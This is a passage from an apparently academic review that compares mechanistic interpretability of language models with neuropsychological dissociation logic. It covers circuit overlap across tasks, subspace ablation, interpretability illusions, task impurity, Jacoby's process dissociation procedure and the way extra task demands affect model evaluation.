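In this formula, *m* is the intact model's preference for the correct answer, *m*₀ is its preference when every edge carries activations from the alternative input, and *m*_C is its preference when only the edges outside the circuit carry them. If *m* is 4, *m*₀ is −3 and *m*_C is 3, the circuit's faithfulness is 6/7, or about 86 per cent.

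### Ten tasks and two measures of similarity

Hanna and colleagues found circuits for five formal and five functional tasks in five models with 2 to 8 billion weights each. The formal tasks included verb agreement and the plurals of invented words ("one trult, two trults"). The functional tasks included naming capital cities and tracking which object is in which box.

They compared circuits by overlap and by cross-task faithfulness. Overlap is the number of edges that two circuits share, divided by the number that appear in either. Cross-task faithfulness is the faithfulness of one task's circuit when the model performs another task.

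| Pairs of tasks | Median overlap | Median cross-task faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Two formal tasks | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Two functional tasks | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| One formal and one functional | 0.11 | 0.01 or 0.05, depending on whose circuit the model uses |

The circuits for formal tasks overlap little with each other or with the circuits for functional tasks. If models had one network for all formal competence, the formal circuits should overlap heavily with each other and hardly at all with the functional ones. When the researchers grouped the circuits by overlap, the groups did not match the division between formal and functional tasks. But when they grouped the tasks by which circuits could perform them, all five formal tasks fell into one group.

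The two measures can disagree because overlap counts every edge equally. If two circuits share only a few edges, but those edges have the largest effects on the output, one circuit can partly perform the other's task. A circuit can also fail at another task despite sharing many minor edges with that task's circuit, because it lacks one edge the task requires. Overlap also understates how similar two tasks are. Choosing a later year and choosing a higher price are nearly the same problem, yet the overlap among circuits for such variants in Llama 3 was only 0.25 to 0.31.

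Cross-task faithfulness is thus better evidence that formal tasks share something, but the median of 0.11 means that a circuit for one formal task typically recovered only about a ninth of the performance on another. Hanna and colleagues conclude that models have a loose collection of formal mechanisms that different tasks use in different combinations. The grouping was clearer when they built circuits from whole components or single output dimensions instead of edges. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* also found that attention heads can be specific to particular language functions, while the different aphasia-like profiles remain highly entangled.

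The overlap between formal and functional circuits was small but well above chance, as simulated random circuits mostly had an overlap below 0.02. It persisted when the researchers rewrote the functional tasks without sentences, for example as "apple: G, computer: F", so the tasks' wording did not explain it. Much of the shared part consisted of connections between layers of neurons throughout the model, and every circuit included all of those layers.

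### Forty-six tasks in larger models

Han and colleagues found a much sharper division. They studied six models, with between 24 billion and 123 billion weights, using 46 tasks: 8 on language, 20 on formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and computer code), 9 on physical reasoning and 9 on social reasoning. A typical pair of social reasoning questions was "Ali just won the competition. How does Ali feel?" and the same text with "lost" in place of "won".

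For each task, they scored every neuron by attribution patching and kept the top 0.1 per cent, which was 1,311 to 2,523 neurons depending on the model. These sets overlapped by 12.9 per cent on average for two tasks in the same domain and by 3.0 per cent for tasks in different domains. A program that grouped the tasks by overlap alone nearly recovered the four domains. The pattern was similar in all six models, which is some evidence that it holds for large language models in general.

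They then ablated the top neurons for one task while the model performed a different task. They did this by activation patching from the alternative version of the question, which pushes the model towards the wrong answer. Accuracy fell by 25.9 percentage points when the two tasks belonged to the same domain and by 2.5 when they did not. (A breakdown by model gives averages of 23.5 and 2.7.)

| Domain whose neurons they ablated | Loss on other tasks in that domain | Loss on tasks in other domains |
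|---|---|---|
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 points | 3.0 points |
| Language | 20.4 points | 0.5 points |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 points | 4.1 points |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 points | 2.0 points |

Ablating neurons from the reasoning domains lowered scores on the language tasks by only 0.4 points on average. Language and reasoning therefore show a crossover, which a single shared resource cannot explain.

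### Why the two studies seem to disagree

The studies nearly agree about tasks of the same kind. Hanna and colleagues found an overlap of 15 per cent between formal circuits, and Han and colleagues found 12.9 per cent within domains. They differ about tasks of different kinds, where the figures are 11 and 3 per cent. One likely reason is how much of the model each study counted. Hanna and colleagues kept adding edges until a circuit could do its task, while Han and colleagues stopped at a fixed 0.1 per cent of neurons. The latter also tried other cut-offs, averaging the overlaps over six models and measuring the losses in one, Qwen2.5-32B:

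| Share of neurons selected | Overlap within domains | Overlap across domains | Loss within domain | Loss across domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 12.8% | 2.4% | 15.0 points | 1.2 points |
| 0.1% | 12.9% | 3.0% | 18.3 points | 2.0 points |
| 1% | 9.8% | 4.7% | 29.0 points | 6.2 points |
| 5% | 14.1% | 10.2% | 43.0 points | 16.6 points |

At 5 per cent, the overlaps are 14.1 and 10.2 per cent, close to the 15 and 11 per cent in the smaller models. The match may be partly coincidental, since one study counted neurons and the other counted edges, and larger sets overlap more by chance. But two random sets of 5 per cent would overlap by only about 2.6 per cent. The neurons that matter most are specific to a domain, but those that matter somewhat less are much more widely shared, so whether researchers find modules or a good deal of common machinery depends on how many neurons they include.

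Even the smallest sets are not completely separate. Two random sets, each with 0.1 per cent of the neurons, would overlap by about 0.05 per cent, so the 3.0 per cent overlap across domains is about 60 times what chance would produce. Two tasks in the same domain overlap by 12.9 per cent, which means they share only about 23 of every 100 top neurons.

### What the top neurons show about the rest

The losses in the main experiment are large partly because the replacement activations push the model toward a wrong answer. In Qwen2.5-32B, Han and colleagues also tried mean ablation, which replaces activations with their averages and so avoids this problem. The loss within the domain dropped from 32.9 points to 8.0 for formal reasoning, from 19.6 to 6.2 for language, from 14.9 to 1.8 for physical reasoning and from 5.6 to 1.9 for social reasoning. The model could therefore keep most of its performance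 without these neurons' information, either because backups take over or because many other neurons already contribute.

Minimal pairs also hide components that tasks share. A model has to recognise an addition problem in both "86 + 15 =" and "86 + 16 =". A neuron that does this equally for both has the same activation on each, so its attribution is zero even if the task depends on it. Attribution patching is meant to find only the components that distinguish one answer from another. Han and colleagues also scored neurons only at the last token before the answer, so they would miss neurons that contribute at earlier tokens.

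The same feature of the design could make ablations look more selective than they are. The two addition problems have the same grammar, so a neuron that tracks grammar will have nearly the same activation on both, and exchanging one value for the other will do almost nothing. Mean and zero ablation avoid this problem. Ablating the language neurons with these methods still lowers performance in other domains by only 0.6 and 0.7 points, so the dissociation in Qwen2.5-32B is real, although the losses within language are smaller too.

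This also helps to explain the conflict with AlKhamissi and colleagues, who found that a model without its language units could not do any task in words. Their units respond to meaningful sentences in general, whereas the language neurons in the later study are the ones that help a model choose between forms such as "this" and "these" or decide which category a word belongs to. A model can lose some of this ability and still understand a question about a falling lamp.

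The most vivid evidence comes from one model's answers to one question, about a rubber band left in a hot car. Some answers had faulty grammar but sound physics, and others had the reverse. Han and colleagues zeroed 5 per cent of neurons, rather than the top 0.1 per cent, to make the errors visible in a single answer. Only the ablations across all the tasks can establish the dissociation that this example illustrates.

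Those ablations show that each domain has some specific neurons, but not that the domains use largely separate systems. Two tasks can dissociate completely when each needs one small part that the other does not, as in Chater's example of the allergies. Shared neurons, in turn, do not show that two functions are inseparable, because the functions may still use different directions in a layer's activity. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026) reports this for grammar and meaning.

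### Vocabulary, task design and GPT-2

Tasks in the same domain also resemble each other on the surface. Physical questions mention objects and materials, while social ones mention people and feelings. Han and colleagues therefore sorted the tasks by prompt similarity and checked how well this recovered the four domains, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. Sorting by shared neurons scored 0.78. The best of four measures of prompt similarity, which compares the meanings of whole sentences, scored 0.39, and a simple comparison of vocabulary scored 0.12.

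They also tested whether belonging to the same domain still predicted shared neurons after allowing for similar prompts. It did, but the coefficient was only 0.14 when they measured similarity by sentence meaning, compared with 0.38 to 0.47 for the other three measures. Similar meaning therefore seems to account for a substantial part of the clustering, but not all of it.

Some tasks within the same domain still share a format. Seven of the nine physical tasks use the same template, with two solved examples before the question, and eight of the twenty formal tasks are sums with two or three numbers, written in digits or words. Neurons that handle a particular format could therefore raise the overlap within both domains. However, three social tasks also use two solved examples, which would raise the overlap across domains instead.

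The answers are a more serious problem, because the researchers compared only the prompts for similarity. In many formal tasks the answer is a number, in three social tasks it is an emotion, and in most language tasks it is a particular form of a word. The researchers scored neurons just before the model answers, so some of the top neurons may help to produce a number or the name of an emotion, whatever reasoning led to it.

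GPT-2 Small served as a further control. It got both versions of a question right 77 per cent of the time on the language tasks, but only 3 to 9 per cent of the time on the three kinds of reasoning. Guessing would give 25 per cent, and GPT-2 scored lower on reasoning because it usually preferred the same answer to both versions. Its overlap within domains was 2.7 times its overlap across them, compared with 3.5 to 5.9 times in the large models. Without the language tasks, GPT-2's ratio fell to 1.6, which was barely distinguishable from chance.

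The method would therefore not find the reasoning clusters in just any model that reads these prompts. But GPT-2 hardly distinguished between the two versions, so attribution patching had little to trace. A larger model might distinguish between them, for example, by inferring how Ali feels from what people want out of competitions, or by relying on an association between "won" and "joyful". Either would produce clusters that GPT-2 lacks. The control shows that the clusters depend on being able to do the tasks, but not that each one reflects a distinct kind of reasoning.

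### Why social reasoning is the weakest case

Neurons for one social task overlap significantly more with those for other social tasks (8.6 per cent) than with those for tasks in other domains (3.0 per cent). The ablation results show the same pattern but are not statistically significant. Ablating social neurons lowered scores by 7.9 points on other social tasks and by 2.0 points in the remaining domains. Ablating the neurons of other domains lowered scores on social tasks by 3.7 points, almost half as much as ablating social neurons did.

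One possible reason is that the domain mixes tasks such as inferring emotions, attributing beliefs, recognising who is whose boss, and judging what is moral or polite. Han and colleagues grouped these tasks because they expected all of them to engage the brain's network for thinking about other minds, but many of the tasks have not been tested in people. Neuroscientists usually locate that network with stories about false beliefs, which are a much narrower test. If a model handles politeness and belief in different ways, the neurons it uses for one should not matter much for the other.

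Another possibility is that some social questions need general knowledge more than social inference. Working out that someone who goes to the gym every day wants to exercise mostly requires knowing what gyms are for, so the task could depend on neurons from other domains. The effect could also be due to chance, since it is small and nine tasks provide few comparisons. With more tasks of each social type, the ablations could show whether belief, emotion and morality separate from one another.

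### A result that would decide

Neurons specific to language or to one of the three kinds of reasoning are compatible with two very different designs. The four abilities might share most of their components and differ in a few, or each might have a largely complete system of its own and share little beyond the components that read the question and write the answer.

A test of sufficiency could distinguish largely separate systems from shared machinery. For each domain, researchers would find the smallest set of neurons that preserves 85 per cent of a model's performance on new tasks from that domain when all other neurons are fixed at their average activation. They would then remove from each set any neuron that also appears in another set. If the systems are largely separate, the sets will overlap little and each reduced set will still support its domain. If the domains share most of their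 machinery, the reduced sets will not be enough, and ablating only the shared neurons will impair all four domains. The tasks should have the same format and possible answers, such as "yes" and "no", so that researchers do not mistake neurons that help produce particular words for neurons involved in reasoning.

The evidence so far favours shared machinery with some domain-specific parts. Overlap across domains rises quickly as researchers count more neurons. The circuits found by Hanna and colleagues, which did have to be sufficient for their tasks, all included every layer of neurons, but a whole layer counts as shared even if two tasks use different neurons within it. When they built circuits from single output dimensions instead, the circuits took up 12 to 40 per cent of the model and generally overlapped little, even between tasks of the same kind.

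## Separate functions carried by the same neurons

Two functions can be completely separate even if every neuron serves both, so finding that two tasks depend on the same neurons does not show that they share a mechanism.

Suppose a network stores a number *a* for one task and a number *b* for another. Neuron 1 carries *a* + *b*, and neuron 2 carries *a* − *b*. Later parts of the network recover *a* by adding the two activations and halving the result, and *b* by subtracting the second from the first and halving. If *a* is 3 and *b* is 1, the activations are 4 and 2. Setting neuron 1 to zero changes the recovered values to 1 and −1, so both tasks fail. Setting neuron 2 to zero instead makes both values 2, and both tasks fail again.

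A researcher can still remove either function alone. Changing *a* moves the two activations up or down together, while changing *b* moves them in opposite directions. When the activations are 4 and 2, subtracting their average from each removes the contribution of *a* and leaves 1 and −1. The network then recovers 0 for *a* and the correct 1 for *b*. Setting both activations to their average, 3, instead keeps *a* correct and reduces *b* to 0. Together, these two interventions produce a perfect double dissociation that ablating neurons would never reveal.

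### Three levels of separation

Shreya Saha, Benjamin Bergen and Meenakshi Khosla turned this idea into a test in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*. They divide a layer's activity into three subspaces, one for each of two functions and a residual for everything else. A subspace is a set of directions. Each direction is a pattern of activity, such as "both neurons up together", and may involve many neurons.

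The strictest level requires each function to have its own neurons. The next level allows a rotation, so that each function has its own directions, at right angles to those of the other function. The example above passes at this level.

The loosest level allows any invertible linear map, which replaces the activations with weighted sums of them in a way that can be exactly undone. The directions then need not be at right angles. If neuron 1 carries 2*a* + *b* and neuron 2 carries *a* + 2*b*, the directions for *a* and *b* are about 37 degrees apart, so no rotation can separate them. But twice the first activation minus the second is 3*a*, and twice the second minus the first is 3*b*. A researcher can set either result to zero and then convert back to activations.

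The levels are nested, because reordering neurons is a kind of rotation and a rotation is a kind of invertible map. The loosest level is very permissive. If the neurons carried *a* + *b* and *a* + 1.01*b*, subtracting the first from the second and multiplying by 100 would still recover *b*. Saha and colleagues restrict such solutions by limiting how much more the map can stretch some directions than others.

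### The double dissociation index

To score a separation, Saha and colleagues remove each function's subspace in turn and measure how far accuracy falls on both tasks. Their index takes the smaller of the two intended losses and subtracts the larger of the two unintended ones. If the result is negative, they record zero:

DDI = max(min(*S*₁, *S*₂) − max(*C*₁, *C*₂), 0)

Here *S*₁ and *S*₂ are the losses on the targeted tasks, and *C*₁ and *C*₂ are the losses on the other task.

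They applied it to ten small recurrent networks, which process an input over time by repeatedly updating the same units. Each network received noisy signals about motion and colour, and a cue determined which one it had to report. The table gives average accuracy with the general map:

| Subspace removed | Motion task | Colour task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.2% | 87.2% |
| Motion | 50.8% | 83.6% |
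| Colour | 84.6% | 55.8% |
| Residual | 72.4% | 72.0% |

The smaller intended loss is 31.4 points and the larger unintended loss is 3.6, which gives an index of about 0.28. Neither neurons nor rotated directions separated the tasks in these networks. Removing the residual harmed both tasks about equally. The networks therefore had separable parts for motion and colour, but also relied on activity that the two tasks shared.

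A positive index always implies a crossover between the two damaged copies, as long as the differences are not due to chance, but a crossover can also occur when the index is zero. Suppose removing the first subspace lowers the score on task I by 50 points and on task II by 10, while removing the second lowers the score on task I by 20 and on task II by 15. Each copy scores higher than the other on one task, but the index is zero because the smaller intended loss, 15, is less than the larger unintended loss, 20.

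### Two activation functions, two verdicts

The main experiment used recurrent networks with 256 units, each trained on 11 tasks. Saha and colleagues first chose two tasks that should need different computations. One required responding in the direction opposite a stimulus, and the other required choosing the stronger of two stimuli.

They trained two kinds of network that differed in their activation function, the rule that converts a unit's total input into its output. Softplus outputs are always positive, while tanh outputs range from −1 to 1. Both kinds scored above 95 per cent on every task, but the index differed greatly:

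| Level of separation | Softplus | Tanh |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Rotated directions | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| General invertible map | 0.70 | 0.47 |

In the softplus network, 74 per cent of units varied mainly with one of the two tasks, compared with 30 per cent in the tanh network. Searching for a better way to divide the tanh units raised the index only to 0.08. Someone who looked only at neurons would have found modules in the softplus network but not in the tanh network.

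Other work supports the idea that the activation function affects how functions are distributed across units. Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024), in *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, found that when units' outputs had to be positive, clusters of units carried particular computations, and disabling a cluster caused selective deficits. *Single-unit activations confer inductive biases for emergent circuit solutions to cognitive tasks* reports that networks with two other activation functions that never give negative outputs developed similar patterns of activity, while tanh networks developed different ones.

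The contrast between the levels matters more than the exact values. A general map can do anything a rotation can, so the drop from 0.73 to 0.70 in the softplus network must come from the search rather than the network. The general map's figures are also the best from all the subspace sizes and stretching limits that Saha and colleagues tried.

### The test in language models

Saha and colleagues write in their abstract that grammar and meaning "dissociate under subspace ablation" in language models. But their experiment tested whether each subspace could be used to find similar sentences, and did not measure the loss of any ability.

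They trained the maps on 3,900 pairs of sentences with the same meaning. Each pair came with a third sentence that had the same grammatical structure but different words. Training placed sentences with similar meanings close together in one subspace and sentences with similar structures close together in the other. They then took 627 new sentences, each with 70 paraphrases and 70 sentences of the same structure, and checked which of these lay nearest to the original in each subspace.

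In GPT-2 XL, dividing up the neurons gave neither subspace an advantage on its own kind of match. With the general map, the meaning subspace found almost no structural matches. The structure subspace scored 0.95 for the nearest sentence and the meaning subspace 0.79, on a scale where 0 means the two subspaces do equally well and 1 means only the intended one succeeds. The structure result is more striking because the structurally matched sentences had few words in common, while paraphrases often share words.

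This shows that information about grammar and meaning can be read from different directions, but not that the model uses those directions separately. In the motion and colour networks, Saha and colleagues found single directions that predicted the strength of the motion and colour signals well, yet removing one changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point. A test of ability would remove the grammar subspace while a language model is running and check whether the model makes more agreement errors but still answers questions about meaning. The paper's discussion recommends such behavioural tests as a next step.

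### Whether a search can manufacture separation

A general map for 256 units has 65,536 adjustable numbers. With that many, a search trained to find separate functions might find them even where none exist. Testing the map on new data guards against chance fits to the training data, but researchers also need to show that the search fails when it should, for example on tasks known to share a computation or on arbitrary labels.

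Saha and colleagues ran most of these controls, though not in language models:

| Control | Recurrent networks | Image models | Language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| New data for the test | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Functions known to overlap | Yes | Yes | No |
| Shuffled answers or labels | Yes | Yes | No |
| Random maps with the same stretching | Yes | No | No |

The test for overlapping functions paired the task of choosing the stronger stimulus with two variants of that task. One variant added a delay between the stimuli, and the other added stimuli that the network had to ignore. The best settings gave an index of at most 0.052 in softplus networks and 0.002 in tanh networks. Picking the best of many settings therefore cannot by itself explain the index of 0.47 for the unrelated tasks.

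In the motion and colour networks, maps trained on the true answers had an average index of 0.261, compared with 0.010 for maps trained on shuffled answers and 0.0009 for random maps with the same amount of stretching. Flexibility alone is therefore very unlikely to explain the separation in recurrent networks. That explanation is much harder to rule out for language models, because nobody has shown that the same search fails there on arbitrary labels.

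Such a check matters because a related method succeeds even with arbitrary labels. Distributed alignment search trains a direction so that copying a model's activity from one input to another along that direction changes the output as intended. *CausalGym* (2024), a benchmark for such methods, tested it with answers such as "he" and "she" replaced by "dog" and "give". In a model with 6.9 billion weights, the search had an average effect of 9.95 (in log odds) on the real tasks. Subtracting its effect with the arbitrary words left 2.48. The search also found effects in a newly initialised model that had not been trained.

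This control differs from shuffling because the arbitrary words still marked a real distinction, between masculine and feminine subjects. Shuffling the answers tests whether a search can find separation where there is no information, while using arbitrary words tests whether it can connect real information to an output that the model does not normally connect it to. A search that passes the first test may still fail the second.

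The training goal also differs. Distributed alignment search optimizes for a change in the output, while Saha and colleagues mainly optimized for subspaces from which a simple new readout could produce the right answers. Their search is therefore less likely to create an artificial effect. However, they chose among versions of each map partly by how much damage each version caused.

The restriction to linear maps is essential. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that, under fairly weak assumptions, an unrestricted non-linear map can match any network to any algorithm for the task the network performs. In their experiments, non-linear maps reached 100 per cent agreement even with randomly initialised language models, while linear maps came close only once the model was fully trained.

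### Directions the network does not normally use

A direction can pass a test on new data and still misrepresent how a network works. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) show this in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* with a network that has three hidden units and copies its input *x* to its output. Units 1 and 3 carry *x*, and unit 2 is always zero. The output is twice unit 2 plus unit 3, so unit 1 has no effect.

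Suppose a researcher copies activity along the direction in which units 1 and 2 increase together from a run with input 5 into a run with input 1. The activations of the three units change from 1, 0 and 1 to 3, 2 and 1, and the output becomes 5. The output changes because the intervention uses the information in unit 1, which normally has no effect on the output, to activate unit 2, which is normally inactive. The direction therefore seems to carry the input to the output, although only unit 3 normally does so.

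Removing the direction is just as misleading. With an input of 5, the units change from 5, 0 and 5 to 2.5, −2.5 and 5, and the output falls to zero. Disabling units 1 and 2 outright would have left the output at 5. Testing on new data would not reveal the mistake, because the same thing happens for every input. Shuffling the answers would not reveal it either, because unit 1 does carry *x*. However, unit 2 takes a value it never normally has, which is a sign that something is wrong. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) finds that interventions commonly push networks into such unnatural states, so it would be useful to add a check for them to the controls.

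Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 Small when the model had to complete a sentence with "Mary" rather than "John". Copying activity along one trained direction in a layer's neurons reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7 per cent, but copying the entire layer's activity increased it by 8 per cent. At least three quarters of the dimensions in that layer's neurons cannot affect the rest of the model, so a search can easily find a direction that includes inactive information. When the researchers removed the inactive part of the direction, the reduction fell to 13.5 per cent. A direction in the residual stream kept nearly all its effect under the same test, so the search does not always mislead.

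In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion". The direction in GPT-2 changed the model's answer only 4.2 per cent of the time, which they consider a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had argued that the shift still matters, because three components with the same effect would together change the answer.

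Wu and colleagues also apply the test to unit 3 of the small network, the unit that produces the output. Removing the inactive part of its direction reduces the output from 5 to 1.8, so a correct explanation seems to fail the test. Rescaling the shortened direction to its standard length brings the output back to 5, but the misleading direction then passes too. With or without rescaling, the test cannot distinguish the two directions in this network.

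Comparing the effect of copying part of a state with the effect of copying all of it avoids some of this dispute. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, propose using the entire state at the same place as the reference, because copying it requires no search for a direction. In one small model judging film reviews, copying along a trained direction changed the output three times as much as copying the entire final state. Across fourteen models, training the direction to match a target effect instead of producing the largest one removed most of this excess. The comparison shows how much of an effect the network itself produces, but not whether the rest is an illusion or a hidden pathway. Tanyel and Ayvaz measured the effects of copying activity, so their numbers do not apply to experiments that remove it.

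The double dissociations in the recurrent networks show that a researcher can disrupt one function and largely spare the other. Given these disputes, the dissociations are weaker evidence that the networks normally keep the functions apart in exactly those subspaces.

### What a negative result for neurons means

If ablating neurons fails to separate two functions, they may share their computation or use separate directions across the same neurons. In the tanh networks, the neuron-level index was zero in both cases. Only the further search distinguished them, raising the index to 0.47 for the unrelated tasks but leaving it near zero for the overlapping ones. Finding that language and reasoning use overlapping neurons is therefore weak evidence that a model cannot separate the two.

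Failure to separate two functions with linear maps does not prove that they are inseparable. The search may have missed a solution, or the functions may separate only under a non-linear map. Success with a non-linear map would mean little, however, without further restrictions on the map. The failure with linear maps is more informative if the same search, with the same settings, separates another pair of functions in the same network.

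Neuropsychologists face a stricter limit, because a stroke destroys neurons and cannot remove just one direction of activity across them. If two functions used separate directions in the same tissue, patients would tend to lose both together, and the case records would show only an association. Brain scans can also miss this kind of separation. Researchers have not found a reliable division between grammar and meaning among the small blocks of tissue that scanners measure, but the two could still use different patterns of activity within those blocks.

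## Task impurity: why a test score is not a measure of one ability

Researchers who disable neurons or directions in a model judge the effect by the model's test scores. But every score depends on the ability being tested and on others, such as seeing the materials, keeping the instructions in mind and giving the answer in the right form. Neuropsychologists call this task impurity.

The standard example of task impurity is the Wisconsin card sorting test, which is used to assess how well people switch between rules. *Multiple Levels of Control Processes for Wisconsin Card Sorts* describes the procedure. Four cards show one red triangle, two green stars, three yellow crosses and four blue circles, respectively. The person matches each new card to one of the four by colour, number or shape, and is told only whether the match was right. For example, a card with two red circles matches the triangle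 by colour, the stars by number and the blue circles by shape. After a run of correct matches, the tester changes the rule without warning.

The main score on the card-sorting test is the number of perseverative errors, in which the person keeps using a rule after feedback has shown it to be wrong. Brenda Milner found that patients who had lost large parts of their frontal lobes made many more of these errors than patients whose surgery was further back in the brain. Psychologists came to treat card sorting as a leading test of executive functions, the processes that control other mental activity.

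A person who cannot switch rules will make perseverative errors on a rule-switching test, but these errors can have other causes. *Are poor set-shifting and central coherence associated with everyday function* points out that the person may have lost track of earlier feedback or be unable to suppress a response that used to be correct. Snyder, Miyake and Hankin (2015), in *Advancing understanding of executive function impairments and psychopathology*, note that the test also requires people to learn from feedback.

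Snyder and colleagues averaged three meta-analyses and found that people with obsessive-compulsive disorder scored about half a standard deviation below others on tests classed as measuring switching. *Neuropsychological Research in Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder* describes another meta-analysis, which separated the scores that depend on switching from other scores on the same tests and found no evidence of a deficit in switching itself. The low scores may therefore reflect something else that the tests require.

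### How impurity creates and conceals dissociations

Suppose patient A has lost much of her sight and patient B much of his hearing. A does badly at card sorting and repeats spoken digits well, while B does the reverse. The scores cross over because A has lost sight and B has lost hearing, not because either has lost flexibility or short-term memory. Warrington and Shallice tested KF's hearing and speech separately to rule out explanations of this kind.

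Impurity can also hide a dissociation. If two tests share an extra demand, losing the ability to meet it lowers both scores, even when one of the target abilities is intact. When AlKhamissi and colleagues disabled a model's language units, it failed every task posed in words, so the scores could not show whether it could still reason. A patient may also pass a test by unintended means. If the rule in card sorting always changes after ten correct matches, someone who has trouble noticing the change might learn to predict it by counting.

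Subtracting one score from another removes the effect of some unwanted demands. In one task that Snyder and colleagues recommend, people see a number and a letter together, and a cue indicates which to classify. The score is how much longer they take when the task has just changed than when it stays the same. Both kinds of trial require seeing the characters and pressing a key, so the time for these steps cancels out if it is the same in both.

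### Several tests of one ability

The neuropsychologist Paul Burgess discussed task impurity in the 1990s, and Akira Miyake and colleagues offered an influential remedy in 2000. *The Lexicon and Morphosyntax of Child Spanish as Predictors of Inhibition* describes how they gave people several tests of each executive function and studied what those tests had in common. Psychologists call this common factor a latent variable.

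Inhibition is the ability to suppress an automatic response. In one test of it, people see the word "red" printed in blue and have to name the colour of the ink. In another, they have to look away from a flash of light. Both tests require inhibition, but they make different demands on reading and eye movements, so a score based on what they share, called a latent variable, should measure inhibition better than either test alone. If every test in the set also rewards speed, however, the latent variable will include speed.

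The remedy works only if the tests correlate well enough. In *Individual Differences in Inhibitory Control*, tests of inhibition did not form a satisfactory common factor, and between 77 and 95 per cent of the variation in their scores remained unexplained. The tests may have been too impure, or inhibition may not be a single ability. Tests of switching also correlate weakly with each other, but other researchers have extracted a common factor from them, which gives some support to the idea that inhibition is not a single ability.

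### Jacoby's process dissociation procedure

In 1991 the psychologist Larry Jacoby proposed giving people the same test under two opposing instructions and using algebra to separate the processes behind their answers. In a common version, people study a list of words that includes "motel" and later see the letters "mot". Under the inclusion instruction, they complete the letters with a studied word or, if they cannot remember one, with the first word that comes to mind. Under the exclusion instruction, they must complete them with a word that was not on the list.

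Let *R* be the probability that a person consciously recollects the studied word, and *A* the probability that it comes to mind automatically. Under inclusion, the person writes "motel" if they recollect it, or if they don't recollect it but it comes to mind anyway. Under exclusion, someone who recollects the word avoids it, so "motel" appears only when it comes to mind without recollection:

inclusion = *R* + *A*(1 − *R*)

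exclusion = *A*(1 − *R*)

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives *R*. If people write studied words 70 per cent of the time under inclusion and 30 per cent under exclusion, *R* is 0.70 − 0.30, or 0.40. *A* is then 0.30 / (1 − 0.40), or 0.50.

The procedure assumes that *R* and *A* are the same under both instructions. It also assumes that they are independent, so a word is equally likely to come to mind automatically whether or not the person recollects it. Tim Curran and Douglas Hintzman challenged the independence assumption in 1995, arguing that some words are easier than others both to recollect and to retrieve automatically.

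For example, suppose half the words have an *R* of 0.70 and an *A* of 0.80, and the other half have an *R* of 0.10 and an *A* of 0.20. The true averages are 0.40 for *R* and 0.50 for *A*. The exclusion score is the average of 0.80 × 0.30 and 0.20 × 0.90, which is 0.21, and the inclusion score is 0.61. The formula gives the correct *R*, 0.40, but an *A* of 0.35 instead of 0.50.

Suppose longer study raises *R* by 0.20 for every word and leaves *A* unchanged. The exclusion score falls to 0.11, and the formula gives an *R* of 0.60 and an *A* of 0.28. A researcher would report that longer study improves recollection and weakens automatic memory, although automatic memory stayed the same.

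The same algebra could help to separate recalled from reasoned answers in a language model. In a hypothetical test, a researcher gives a model 100 famous puzzles in their original wording, then the same puzzles with one detail changed so that the famous answer is wrong. *R* is now the probability that the model reasons its way to the right answer, and *A* is the probability that it recalls the famous answer. If the model gives the famous answer to 90 of the original puzzles and 20 of the altered ones, *R* is 0.70 and *A* is about 0.67.

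Independence would probably fail here too. A puzzle found on thousands of web pages usually appears with worked solutions, so training may help a model both remember the answer and reason about the problem. The change may also make the puzzle harder, in which case *R* would differ between the two versions.

### Extra demands and weaker models

Developmental psychologists have long argued that young children fail some tests because of demands unrelated to the ability in question. *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (Hu and Frank, 2024) examined whether such demands hurt weaker models more than stronger ones. The study tested 13 openly available models with 1 to 70 billion weights, each under a more demanding and a less demanding method.

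For two kinds of reasoning, the more demanding method required the model to write the answer, and the less demanding one required it to give the correct answer a higher probability than the alternatives. One problem was to find the price of a coat, given that a chair and the coat cost $13 together and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. The answer is $1.50, but many people first think of $3.

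Hu and Frank's other comparison concerned language. They measured whether a model gave "Rachelle had bought that chair" a higher probability than "Rachelle had bought that chairs". They also asked the model directly which sentence was more grammatical, which requires it to understand the question and reply with a number. Similarly, they compared the probability a model gave to the last word of a passage with the probability it gave to that word when asked to predict it.

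Hu and Frank called the difference between the two methods the demand gap. They measured it in log odds, except in word prediction. This scale stretches differences near 0 and 100 per cent, so a fall from 98 to 95 per cent counts for about as much as a fall from 80 to 60. Without this correction, the gap might shrink in larger models just because their scores were close to the maximum.

The gap was significantly smaller in larger models for number patterns, grammar and word prediction, but not for problems like the one about the coat. It also shrank during the training of one 7-billion-weight model. In the Pythia family, however, the gap on the reasoning tasks hardly changed with size. On the direct question about grammar, the Pythia and OLMo models scored near chance at every size tested, so their results could not show whether the gap would close in stronger models. The main result also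 depends on log odds being a fair way to compare models.

Hu and Frank's models are now old and weak, but extra demands still affect stronger ones. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) tested ten models released in 2025 on the same abstract reasoning problems in two formats. When the models had to write an answer instead of choosing one of eight, Claude Sonnet 4's score fell from 56 to 38.5 per cent, while GPT-5's rose from 54 to 60.5. With 200 problems, GPT-5's rise could be chance, but Claude's fall almost certainly was not. The researchers had switched off Claude's step-by-step reasoning for this test, which may explain part of the difference between the two models. Choosing from a list is not always less demanding than writing an answer, because a long list of plausible wrong answers can distract a model.

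### Comparing many tests over many models

Factor analysis applies the idea of a latent variable to a large set of models. The researcher makes a table with one row for each model and one column for each test, then calculates the correlation between each pair of tests. A factor is an unobserved quantity that would account for these correlations. A test's loading is the strength of its relationship to the factor.

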